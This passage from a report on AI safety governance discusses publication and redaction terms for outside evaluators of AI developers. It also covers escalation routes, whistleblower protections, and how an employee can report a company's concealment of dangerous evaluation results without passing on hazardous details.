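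The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state investigator had trouble finding out what the company had redacted, and an ordinary reader of a safety report would have much less chance of doing so.

### Publication terms for outside evaluators

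Evaluators usually negotiate what they may publish before they start work. Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure and discuss an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of the findings.

| Terms | What the public learns | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing, not even that the assessment happened | Everything |
| Statement only | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | All the findings |
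| Summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Sensitive details, and most of the evidence stays private |
| Detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well | Sensitive details |
| Either report with an exit clause | Possibly only the purpose and dates | All the findings, if it uses the clause |

A report's length is therefore weak evidence of how much the evaluator was free to disclose. METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident is detailed, but OpenAI had a very broad right to redact it. The companies had no veto over METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, yet METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

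Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower terms, under which a developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot. For example, a developer might argue that evidence of weak safeguards would help its competitors. The contract should therefore let someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions.

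The best argument for an exit clause is that without one, a nervous company might refuse to be assessed. Even a private assessment can lead a company to fix problems. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, the company fixed a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of hearing about it. But a company is most tempted to use the clause when the findings are bad, so the clause would bias the public record, just as unpublished uplift trials do. Charnock and colleagues see a similar problem with one-off assessments, because a developer may be more willing to arrange one when it expects a good result.

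If an evaluator publishes on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, readers can more easily notice a missing report and ask why. The developer's response should also be public, including which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others.

Evaluators also need somewhere to take a serious finding that the developer ignores. Charnock and colleagues suggest going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. The government could receive a largely unredacted report even if the public did not.

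Contracts should also preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation by the developer or their own organisation. The EU directive covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors, so it probably protects many evaluators who report breaches of the AI Act. It is less certain to protect unpaid evaluators. SB 53 protects only the developer's employees.

### Reporting concealment without the dangerous details

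An employee who suspects a cover-up should normally speak to an employment or whistleblower lawyer before copying anything. US federal law gives her immunity from trade secret liability if she discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member countries to make free, independent advice available, for example through the Whistleblowers Authority in the Netherlands.

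An employee's lawyer needs to know what the employee signed, what the company told the public, what the employee knows to be false, and whom she has already told. A description such as "the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon" is detailed enough. The lawyer does not need the prompt or the answer, and may have no secure way to store them. If the employee wants a scientific opinion on whether a result is alarming, she can ask about a hypothetical study with the same number of participants and effect size. She should first check with the lawyer that those figures would not identify the company or break her agreement.

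She should not take files she has no right to open. The directive generally protects her from liability for obtaining information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking.

Her report to the regulator can then describe the concealment without reproducing the hazard. It should cover:

- the model, the date of the evaluation and the general kind of harm
- the threshold the result crossed, and where the company published that threshold
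- what the company later told customers or officials, and when
- the title, date and location of the memo and the full results
- who else knows, and whether anyone is likely to delete the evidence
- which details she has left out because they are dangerous

The regulator learns from the last item that it needs a secure way to receive the rest. Its technical staff can then request the transcripts from the company or arrange for her to show them under controlled conditions. This matches the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which would limit such material to the few people who have to act on it.

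The memo's title and date may be the most useful facts in her report. A company can answer a broad demand for "information about safety incidents" with blog posts, but that is harder when an investigator asks for a document by name.
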